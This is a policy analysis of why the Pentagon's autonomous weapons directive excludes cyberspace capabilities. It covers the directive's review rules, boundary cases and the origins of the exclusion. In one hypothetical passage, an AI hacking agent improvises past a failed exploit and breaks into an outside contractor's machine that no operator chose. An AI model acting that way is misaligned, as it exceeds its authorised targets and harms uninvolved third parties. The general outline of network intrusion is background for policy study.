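# The exclusion of cyberspace capabilities from the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive (DoD Directive 3000.09)

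## What does Directive 3000.09 require?

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the American military's rules for weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Ashton Carter issued the first edition in November 2012 as Deputy Secretary of Defense. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a revised edition that took effect on January 25, 2023. Everyone in the department who builds or uses such weapons must follow the directive's design and testing rules, and some of the weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials. The directive covers armed drones, guided missiles and gun systems. Both editions contain a line that excludes autonomous tools for attacking computer networks (the exclusion).

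### An internal order

A DoD directive is an internal order from the department's leadership that sets a policy and gives each office its part in carrying it out. Directive 3000.09 binds the Secretary's staff, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations, including US Cyber Command) and the defense agencies, including the National Security Agency. It does not bind the CIA, which is outside the department, or arms manufacturers, though a company that hopes to sell the Pentagon an autonomous weapon has to build one that the Pentagon is allowed to buy.

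Congress never enacted the directive, so the department can rewrite it without a vote, and a president can order a rewrite. Donald Trump did so in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, which gives the Secretary of War (a title the Secretary of Defense has also used since September 2025) 90 days to issue an update and requires annual reviews after that.

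Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to provide information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists three such statutes. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain why it was made. The 2025 act added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act added notice of every waiver. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a draft of the 2027 act that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Secretary could then no longer drop the review on his own authority.

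### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive categorizes weapons by what the human operator does, not by how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out. The Harpy detects and destroys enemy radar emitters without anyone having to select the particular radar first.

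With a semi-autonomous weapon system, the operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets, and the weapon is meant to engage nothing else. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 worked this way. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a small drone that can circle over an area before diving into its target. A person flew it and chose the target, and its guidance could continue the pursuit if the radio link dropped. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, so long as the operator decides what to attack.

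Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous can depend on what counts as a "specific target group." A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not, so a drone ordered to destroy any tank of a certain model it encounters would be autonomous. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it then hunted for the tanks one by one.

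An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages its own targets, but its operators can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way, with an "operator on the loop". But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to strike, which in practice makes the Altius semi-autonomous. The same aircraft can therefore belong to either category, depending on how a military operates it. If a weapon has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, the department treats it as autonomous when deciding who must approve it.

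In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this definition functional rather than physical. They complain that people in the military still apply it only to the object that flies or explodes, and they want it to cover the software that assigns targets to a whole fleet of drones. Their reading is fair, because the words "select and engage targets" don't require a warhead. Without the exclusion, it would be unclear how those words apply to software that attacks other software.

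### Duties for every covered weapon

The directive's best-known requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

Testing takes up much more of the text. The military services must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures, and they must look for unanticipated emergent behavior. If the weapon contains AI, testers must also confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Software changes made after the first operational trials need their own tests, to make sure that they have not weakened a critical safety feature.

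The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. For example, if a commander sends a loitering munition to search one valley for forty minutes and it finds nothing in that time, it may not search the next valley without the operator's input.

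Operators must have controls they can understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The technology and its data sources must be auditable. Any AI in the weapon must also follow the department's five ethical principles for AI. One of these, "governable," calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

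Most of these duties are meant to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The department wants to keep the risk at an acceptable level while the weapon remains effective. It does not demand the lowest possible risk, which it could reach only with weapons that never fire.

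Every covered weapon also needs a weapons legal review, in which a lawyer checks that the military can use the weapon consistently with the law of war and other applicable law. This requirement comes from separate directives on acquisition and the law of war, so it does not depend on 3000.09.

### Senior review

An autonomous weapon system also needs senior review unless it falls under one of four exemptions, which mainly cover semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. Senior review has two rounds of approval, and three officials sign each time.

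The process starts with the military service or agency that wants the weapon. If its staff are unsure whether the weapon needs review, they can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which Hicks created in the 2023 revision. The group's members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, testing, AI and legal offices and from the Joint Staff, and they advise the senior officials who make the decision. The service or agency then sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy.

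The first round comes before formal development, so early research needs no signature. For a major program, that is before "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product. Smaller programs reach the same stage after the preliminary design review. The second round comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for real operations. A prototype that troops take into operations counts as fielded, regardless of how the department bought it.

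| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | A design that allows appropriate levels of it | A demonstration that the system, its doctrine and its training allow it |
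| Time and area | A design that stays within the intended limits, or else stops or asks for input | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | Targeting logic and planned use that account for it | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | A design that minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards in place, plus monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Test results, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior |
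| Operators | No separate item | Adequate training, a readable interface, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans for meeting them | Deployment and use consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

In the first round, the officials mostly judge a design and a set of promises, but by the second they should have evidence. If they refuse approval in either round, the service cannot go ahead.

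A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. An existing weapon that gains an autonomous mode for the first time also needs review, unless an exemption applies. The directive's glossary doesn't define "substantially", which leaves much to judgment when a weapon's software changes often.

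In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the two rounds can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirement for senior review. The general design and testing duties still apply under a waiver.

The procedure has confused people both inside and outside the Pentagon. Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department mistook the 2012 version for a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose office managed the 2023 update, said one of its aims was clearer language (Breaking Defense, *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, 2023). Some confusion remains. The Congressional Research Service primer, for instance, states that senior review applies to "covered" semi-autonomous systems, although the directive exempts any weapon with no autonomous mode.

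### The "human in the loop"

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, although many people believe it does. The phrase does not appear in the directive. Semi-autonomous weapons are commonly described as having a human in the loop, supervised ones as having a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones as having a human out of the loop. US policy permits all three, subject to the reviews described above.

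The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in a March note that human judgment over the use of force means that a person assesses the operational environment and decides to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". A commander who sends a Harpy into an area where only enemy radars are transmitting has exercised judgment in this sense, even though nobody approves the final dive.

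The US government has deliberately left open how much judgment is "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper, it called the word a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This flexibility makes it hard for an official to show that a design fails the standard. The Senate committee's draft would make the standard somewhat more specific. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require systems to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of their target selection data and logic. These requirements are closer to a human on the loop than anything in the 2023 text.

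These distinctions drew wider public attention in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The misconception matters for cyber tools too, because bringing them under the directive would not, by itself, require a person to approve each step of an intrusion.

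### Cyber operations and AI hacking agents

A cyberspace capability is software, hardware or a combination of the two designed to create an effect in or through computer networks. Militaries use these capabilities to defend their own networks and to enter other people's. An operation against a foreign network usually begins with gaining access. If the target is the headquarters of an air defense system, for example, the operators study its network from outside and look for a way in, such as a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw.

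The first computer intruders reach is rarely the one they want. They may start on a clerk's laptop and move through the network, collecting passwords, gaining higher privileges and crossing from machine to machine until they reach, for example, the server that combines the radar feeds. They try to avoid notice and often leave themselves a way back in.

Once there, they can collect information, which is espionage, or produce an effect, such as erasing data, shutting down the server or showing false images to the people watching the screens. Both require much the same access, so an operation that began as spying can become an attack with a few more commands.

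Programmers have automated parts of this work for decades. A computer worm, for instance, scans for machines with a certain flaw, breaks into them and copies itself to others without human control. A scripted tool like this can spread well beyond the network its makers intended, but it follows steps they wrote in advance. If it reaches a machine without the flaw, it does whatever the script specifies, which may be nothing.

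An AI hacking agent is an AI system that plans and carries out an intrusion over many steps, choosing its own actions toward a goal that a person has set. It is typically built around a language model connected to ordinary hacking tools. The model proposes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of time. A person may approve every command or none. The defense contractor Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for a broader idea, in which AI systems "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions" for commanders. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fall among the Pentagon's categories of autonomy.

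If the radar server lacks the flaw that the operators counted on, a scripted tool would probably stop. An agent might instead read the error message, search the files it can already reach, find an old password, and try it on a backup machine that belongs to an outside contractor. No programmer wrote that sequence, and no operator chose the contractor's machine as a target. The agent might take a different route on another run with the same goal, so a tester who has read all of its code still does not know which computers it will enter.

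## What does the cyber exclusion say, and is it still in force?

One line in the opening paragraphs of Directive 3000.09 excludes AI hacking agents built for the US military. The line dates from 2012, and the Pentagon reworded it in 2023. Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026, but news coverage up to early December describes no published result, so the 2023 wording still appears to be in force.

### The wording in 2012 and 2023

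The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) did not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations." It also excluded unarmed drones, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance. The department amended the directive in May 2017 to update office titles and references to other documents, changes it described as administrative.

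The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities," but its glossary does not define that term. For some other terms, including "weapon system" and "materiel", the glossary refers readers to the DoD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms. That dictionary follows the military's joint doctrine on cyberspace operations (Joint Publication 3-12) and defines a cyberspace capability as a device or computer program, or any mix of software, firmware and hardware, "designed to create an effect in or through cyberspace." Cyberspace here includes the internet, telecommunications networks, computer systems, and the processors and controllers embedded in other machines, so it can include the chips that run a water pump.

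An AI hacking agent that a military builds from a language model and a set of hacking tools easily fits this definition, because its only purpose is to create effects in networks. The language model alone might not fit, because its developer probably designed it for general use.

The 2012 wording excluded only systems meant for cyberspace operations, which joint doctrine defines as operations whose primary purpose is to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace. The 2023 wording has no such test of purpose. The difference would matter for a cruise missile carrying a module that breaks into an air defense network and blinds it while the missile flies past. Because the purpose of the mission is to hit a bunker, an official could have argued under the 2012 text that the module was simply part of the missile and that the directive covered it. Under the 2023 text, the module itself looks like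 an excluded cyberspace capability. "Capability" is also a looser word than "system" and can describe a single exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of one flaw in other software.

On paper, the new wording excludes somewhat more, mainly cyber tools that are built into another weapon or that support a conventional attack. A stand-alone hacking tool falls outside the directive under either version. There is little sign that the department meant to widen the exclusion. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that the core of the directive "remains unchanged" and attributed the revision to new technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment. The drafters may simply have replaced a clumsy phrase with the military's standard term.

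### How much the exclusion removes

The exclusion is in the part of the directive that sets out what it applies to, so none of the later requirements apply to an excluded tool. For an AI hacking agent, these include the requirements for human judgment, realistic testing, limits on time and area, and senior review. Weapons legal reviews are still required because they come from other orders, and the department adopted its AI ethical principles in a separate memorandum in February 2020.

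An exemption removes far fewer requirements than the cyber exclusion does. For example, a supervised gun system that defends a base is exempt from senior review but must still meet the design and testing requirements. The 2023 edition also requires the Pentagon's acquisition office to ensure that programs document why an exemption applies, once before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders then need specific approval to use or modify the gun in ways that go beyond the exemption.

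The directive requires no such record for a cyber tool. Its flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review starts with a proposed weapon system and has no box for cyberspace capabilities. The text also doesn't name an official who decides whether something is a cyberspace capability. A service could presumably ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, but it would have reason to do so only if it was in doubt.

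The exclusion applies regardless of how much control a person keeps. The directive does not cover a program that chooses its own targets, or one that attacks only the servers an operator has chosen.

Both editions of the directive expressly cover "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force." Kinetic force does its damage through impact or blast, and non-kinetic force works by other means, such as radio energy. Hacking is therefore not excluded merely because it involves no explosion, so the drafters needed a separate line to keep cyber tools out.

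The cyber exclusion covers tools that can search for a target, select it and attack it on their own, which is the combination the directive was written to control in other weapons. Most of the other systems on the list cannot do all three. Unguided bombs cannot select a target, unarmed aircraft cannot attack, and mines and unexploded ordnance can kill without anyone choosing the victim but do not search for one.

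### Cases near the boundary

The exclusion covers code that causes physical destruction as well as code that erases files. Neither wording sets a limit on damage, and the official definition includes effects created "through" cyberspace, such as wrecking a machine by taking over its controls. The best-known example is the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010.

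The makers of an autonomous device that disables truck engines with a non-lethal microwave pulse must meet the directive's design and testing requirements, even though the device is exempt from senior review. Oddly, those requirements do not apply to the makers of an autonomous program that makes a power station's turbine tear itself apart while people are working beside it.

It is debatable whether espionage tools that only copy files create an "effect", but the answer matters little. Such tools are hard to describe as weapon systems, and the 2023 edition separately excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

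Electronic jamming is harder to classify. A jammer floods a receiver with radio energy so that it can't pick out the signal it needs. The 2012 edition exempted autonomous weapons from senior review if they used non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, and it gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. It probably said "some" because the military has also counted missiles that home in on radars as electronic attack, and those are kinetic. The 2023 edition kept the exemption but dropped the example. Ordinary jamming of enemy equipment still fits the exemption, so the makers of a jammer that picks its own targets may skip senior review but must still test it.

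A program manager who wanted to avoid the directive altogether would have only a weak argument for calling a jammer a cyberspace capability. The argument is that a jammer that cuts off a wireless network creates an effect in a telecommunications network, and joint doctrine counts such networks as part of cyberspace. But the military has long treated electronic warfare as separate from cyberspace operations, and such a wide reading would leave the exemption with little to cover.

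The argument is stronger for a transmitter that sends malicious code into an enemy radar through the radar's own antenna. The delivery is electronic attack, but the effect comes from code running on a computer. The text does not specify whether delivery or effect determines how the transmitter is classified. Its makers have testing duties under the directive if it counts as electronic attack, but not if it counts as a cyberspace capability.

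Suppose a small drone lands on a roof, breaks into the building's wireless network and plants malware. The malware is a cyberspace capability, which the directive excludes. If the drone carries no other weapon, it is probably an "unarmed platform", which the directive also excludes. In that case, the directive does not cover any part of the operation. But the glossary does not define "unarmed", so an official could argue that a drone carrying malware is armed.

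Once the drone also carries an explosive charge, the directive covers the drone and the charge, and the drone needs senior review if it chooses by itself which building to blow up. The malware remains excluded. It is less clear whether the directive covers an AI model that controls both the drone and the malware and decides, building by building, whether to hack or to bomb. The sensible reading is that it does, because the model selects targets for a bomb. But the directive has no rule for weapons that are partly cyber tools, although it has one for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

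AI software that picks targets for missiles is not a cyberspace capability in any useful sense, even though it runs on computers and sends its results over a network. It is designed to have an effect on the ground. If passing orders through a network were enough for the exclusion to apply, almost every modern weapon would be exempt from the directive.

Whether the directive covers targeting software depends on whether the software is part of a weapon system. Both editions cover guided munitions that select their own targets, so they cover the code inside those munitions. They should also cover headquarters software that sends targets to launchers without a human decision, at least on the functional reading that Bondar and Mande favor. It is unclear whether they cover a program that only suggests targets to officers. The semi-autonomous category includes weapons that point out possible targets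 to an operator, but a planning tool on a staff officer's laptop may not be part of any weapon.

Some members of Congress evidently think the directive does not currently cover such planning tools. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense authorization bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

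The clearest cyber matter that the directive does cover is protecting weapons against hackers. Makers must build in cybersecurity, and testers must run repeated cyber tests to check that the weapon is "resilient and survivable in contested cyberspace." The directive's definition of a failure includes those caused by enemy cyberattacks and supply chain infiltration.

The 2023 revision strengthened this part. The 2012 text mainly concerned "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties," while the 2023 edition refers to outsiders "interfering with the operation" of the weapon. The newer phrase also covers an intruder who feeds a drone false data without taking control of it. Testers must therefore check how well an American drone withstands enemy hackers, who may now be using AI agents, but the directive does not require them to test an American agent that attacks an enemy's drone.

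Some cases are still unclear. A defensive program on the drone might block an intruder and then break into the computer the attack came from. The blocking is part of the drone's required security, but the counterattack is designed to create an effect in somebody else's network, so it probably falls under the exclusion, even if the same software does both.

### The update that Trump ordered

Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, set a deadline of September 3, 2026, for the update. It links the update and the annual reviews to the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and calls for deliberate adoption of AI that respects the chain of command. The new directive must also be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment."

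The order contains no instruction to keep, narrow or delete the exclusion. Its public text has no separate rules for cyber weapons, though its general rules on AI in national security are broad enough to cover them. The order also provides for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", with the same 90-day deadline. The annex could cover cyber tools without the public knowing.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12, a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He feared that a hurried rewrite would weaken testing and review, and that the weapons fielded as a result might kill American troops, allied soldiers or civilians. He warned that allied governments might then restrict American bases or overflights, and that an adversary could deliberately cause such an accident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

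Gallego put six questions to Hegseth and asked for answers by June 26. They covered:

- safeguards against friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations
- whether the Pentagon had assessed adversaries' plans to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine American access to allied territory
- how it was balancing speed against the danger of enemy manipulation
- protection for civilians in host countries
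- whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory
- the staff available to prevent and respond to civilian harm

The question about manipulation comes closest to cyber operations, but it concerns interference with American weapons. Gallego did not ask about the exclusion or about autonomous tools that the United States might use to hack others.

He had received no reply by the following week, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." This is wrong about the 2023 text, which has no such requirement, and the directive does not apply to cyber tools anyway. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that the current version was drafted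 to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

The short deadline made a major change to the cyber exclusion unlikely. A veteran of Pentagon policy deliberations told Breaking Defense (2026) that three months was enough for modest changes but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly. Deleting the exclusion would take few words, but the department would then have to work out what it means for software to "select and engage" a target, and which of its many cyber tools count as weapons.

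The rewrite was still pending when Just Security discussed it on July 24, and the September deadline has since passed. In late September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that calls for the command to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. The memo defines the command's mission in terms of "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Vincent mentions neither a new version of Directive 3000.09 nor any role for the command in cyber operations.

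The department may have issued an update and restricted its circulation. That would break with past practice, since it cleared both earlier editions for public release. The department would also have to notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days, though the committees might not publish the notice. If the department has simply missed the deadline, the exclusion still applies, because the 2023 directive remains in force until the department cancels or replaces it.

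## Why were cyber capabilities left out?

Neither edition of Directive 3000.09 gives a reason for the exclusion. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) lists the excluded systems without explaining why any of them are excluded, and so does the 2023 edition.

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, has given the only published first-hand explanation. He says the group left cyber out because including it would probably have kept the whole policy from being adopted. Other explanations are possible. Experts had not agreed on whether code is a weapon, and secrecy made it hard to write rules for cyber operations. Pentagon researchers also wanted to automate cyberattacks, and the White House already controlled the most serious ones.

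These explanations have less evidence behind them. Scharre mentions definitions and secrecy as difficulties, which gives both explanations some support. A 2012 news report links the exclusion to automation but quotes no official making that link. The idea that existing controls seemed sufficient is only an inference.

### Scharre's account of the drafting

Scharre led the drafting group as a civilian policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. By 2014 he had moved to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, he writes that the group did not consider autonomous cyberweapons "uninteresting or unimportant." The group expected that getting any new policy on autonomy through the Pentagon's bureaucracy would be hard enough. Including cyber operations, he writes, would have multiplied the complexity and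 made it "very likely we would have accomplished nothing at all."

The offices a directive affects must agree to it before the Deputy Secretary signs it. The 2012 draft already had to satisfy the policy and acquisition offices, the Joint Chiefs and the military services. Rules for cyber tools would presumably have brought in Cyber Command, which was about two years old, and the National Security Agency, whose director also ran Cyber Command. Any of them could have delayed the draft or fought over its wording.

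Scharre's reason for the exclusion is unrelated to how dangerous cyber tools are. He does not suggest that the drafters thought them safer than missiles or believed other rules already dealt with the risks. He also does not say whether they expected someone to return to cyber later.

Scharre's explanation is good evidence because he led the drafting and his account is specific. It is also slightly unflattering, since he admits that the group considered the subject important but set it aside because it was difficult. But he wrote only a few sentences about it, some six years later, and the Pentagon has not published drafts or memos to check them against. He can also speak only for the drafters. Ashton Carter, who signed the directive, and the offices whose agreement the group needed may have had their own reasons for accepting the exclusion.

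### What made cyber complicated

Just before he gives his reason, Scharre describes the state of the field, though he does not list the complications he had in mind. Few people outside a specialist community understood cyberwarfare, partly because of the secrecy around it. Governments were still working out what behavior they would accept from each other in cyberspace. Experts did not agree on what a "cyberweapon" was, and the concept of an autonomous weapon was also new.

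Military lawyers were struggling with the same problem of definition. Gary Brown was the senior legal adviser at Cyber Command from 2010 to 2012, and Andrew Metcalf held the equivalent post at the Marine Corps' cyber headquarters. In *Easier Said than Done* (2014), they describe how hard it was to turn academic debates about cyber law into advice a commander could use. They cite an earlier law review article by Duncan Blake and Joseph Imburgia on whether militaries should legally review certain capabilities and what would follow from calling them weapons.

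The directive's main category depends on whether a weapon can "select and engage" targets, and it is unclear what those words mean for a worm that copies itself through hundreds of computers before it reaches the one it was built to damage. The drafters could not easily have avoided asking whether such a worm engages every computer along the way or only the last. Scharre points out that a lot of malware is autonomous in a sense simply because it replicates itself, which no drone or missile can do. On a broad reading of "select and engage", many ordinary cyber tools would have needed approval from three senior officials.

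Stuxnet would have been a hard case too. It carried out its attack without human control, but its makers had built in limits on its spread and a date to shut itself down. The drafters would have had to decide whether such limits made the worm acceptable, made it semi-autonomous, or affected its category at all.

But doubts about definitions do not fully explain the exclusion. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so drafters who were sure that code was not a weapon would have had little need to exclude it. Its exclusion suggests that someone thought the directive might otherwise cover cyber tools. This is weak evidence, though, because the same list excludes unarmed drones, which are not weapons. The drafters may have added some items just to prevent arguments.

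Secrecy probably made the drafting harder, but it would not have ruled out a cyber policy. The directive is public, and detailed rules for offensive cyber tools might have revealed what those tools could do. Officials who did not work on cyber operations would also have known too little about them to write sensible rules. Still, the directive has no exclusion for classified missiles or aircraft, and the department could have put sensitive rules in a classified annex. No official seems to have publicly given secrecy as the reason.

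Scharre found that senior officials still disagreed about autonomy in cyberspace when he interviewed them for his book, several years after the directive came out. Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told him he saw a role for autonomy only in defensive cyber operations. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, was willing to let a machine launch "a cyber counter attack." He compared this to Aegis, a Navy ship defense system that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

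Work knew that a counterattack could go badly wrong. He described a case in which a machine strikes back at a hacker, disables some control system and causes an airplane to crash, although nobody had decided to shoot one down. He proposed building automatic safeguards into the network and keeping people overseeing it. Scharre sees the difference between the two men as a sign of how unclear the subject still was. Their remarks do not show what officials thought in 2012, but agreement would probably have been no easier then.

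### Plan X and the wish to automate

Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* offered another explanation within days of the directive's release on November 21, 2012. It reported that the exclusion gave military programmers more freedom to automate the systems that plan and launch cyber operations, so that commanders could start them faster. According to the article, the Pentagon was pushing for more autonomy in its offensive computer systems because it wanted to respond to threats in real time and had too few specialists to do the work by hand.

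Nextgov's main evidence was Plan X, a DARPA program to build a command system for cyber operations that would let officers manage and launch offensive tools. Part of the research was to find out which steps a machine could take over. DARPA had just published a call for proposals, in which it asked bidders how planners could mark actions for the system to carry out "without operator monitoring" and how a mission's program could keep running by itself "if communications are lost or degraded."

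The new directive would have complicated these requests. A cyber program that keeps running after it loses contact with its operators might have met the rules Nextgov cited on operator controls and time limits, but its makers would have had to show that it did.

There is good evidence that part of the Pentagon wanted more automation in cyber operations at the time, but much less evidence that this caused the exclusion. The Nextgov article quotes no official who made the connection. It relies on the two documents being consistent with each other and coming out at about the same time. Scharre does not mention Plan X when he explains the exclusion. Officials responsible for cyber programs could still have lobbied for the exclusion, and their resistance to including cyber may be part of what he meant by bureaucratic difficulty.

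Plan X did not obviously need the exclusion, because neither edition of the directive requires senior review of early research. Horowitz said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T," or science and technology work. DARPA could therefore have funded years of research on automated cyberattacks before anyone had to ask for approval. The exclusion would have mattered later, if a military service had wanted to turn the research into a weapon.

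If the drafters' main concern had been that cyber defenses must act faster than people can, they could have exempted those defenses from senior review alone, as they did for supervised systems that defend bases and ships. This does not prove that speed was a lesser concern, because an official who also wanted to spare cyber programmers the testing would have preferred a complete exclusion.

AI hacking agents did not exist when the directive was drafted, so the drafters were not making a judgment about them, whatever their motives were. The Plan X document mostly described an older kind of automation, in which a person writes the plan and marks the steps a machine may carry out alone. In 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems looked for flaws in each other's software, exploited them and patched their own. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, considered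 it the first time automated tools had moved beyond applying code that people had written. Yet he told Scharre that nobody knew how to build software that could write new code to reach a goal, and he compared predicting its arrival to predicting the invention of time travel.

### Existing controls on cyber operations

Officials may also have thought that cyber operations already had enough supervision without the directive's review by three Pentagon officials. A secret order that Barack Obama signed in October 2012, a month before the directive came out, required presidential approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. However, nobody involved in the drafting, including Scharre, has given existing supervision as a reason for the exclusion.

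The closest thing to official support for excluding cyber capabilities is a remark about other weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) explains that non-lethal systems and those that protect bases and ships do not need senior review because "existing review processes sufficiently ensure their safe development" and deployment. One could extend this argument to cyber tools, but Horowitz does not, and the directive's testing rules still cover the weapons he describes.

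Approving an operation is also different from approving a weapon. In a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz explained that the directive covers how the military develops and fields weapons, while separate rules tied to the law of war govern decisions to use force. An autonomous drone is subject to both. By the same logic, White House control over cyberattacks would not have made a review of the tools redundant. A busy official in 2012 might still have accepted the argument that it did, but there is no direct evidence that anyone made it.

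### Why the exclusion survived in 2023

Scharre's explanation fits the 2023 edition less well. The department had already had an autonomy policy for ten years, so adding cyber could no longer have prevented it from getting one. Officials gave several reasons for the revision, none of which concerned cyber tools.

The department revised the directive when it did because an administrative rule requires it to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the release "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" and described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements." In 2022, he had named two places to start the update, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon identifies early focus areas for autonomous weapons policy update*. The old text gave duties to offices that no longer existed, such as the acquisition office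 that the department split in two in 2018, and it predated the department's AI ethical principles and its new AI office.

A year after the release, Horowitz called the revision "mostly a good governance move" at a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) event, transcribed in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). He said that people outside the Pentagon suspected it of building killer robots in the basement, while some people inside believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that even Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, made the "human in the loop" mistake in 2021.

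In his 2025 article, Horowitz added that the war in Ukraine had shown the value of weapons that can keep operating when jamming cuts their link to a pilot. This goes further than his 2023 comments but is compatible with them. The ten-year rule determined when the department had to act, and the confusion, the war and the new technology gave it reasons to revise the directive rather than reissue it unchanged.

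Horowitz does not explain the cyber exclusion in the article, at the 2024 event or in the 2026 interview. At the 2024 event, he mentioned cyber only when describing how the United States shares software with its allies. Neither interviewer asked him about the exclusion, so his silence is weak evidence of his views.

Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, does not comment on the cyber exclusion either, although its wording changed in the new edition. He goes through that edition line by line and remarks on some very small changes. For example, testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon where it previously had to "ensure" that the weapon worked, and an "and" in the waiver clause has become an "or." He had promised to discuss only the most significant changes, so he probably saw the change to the cyber line as minor. He does not say whether he thought the original reason for the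 exclusion still applied.

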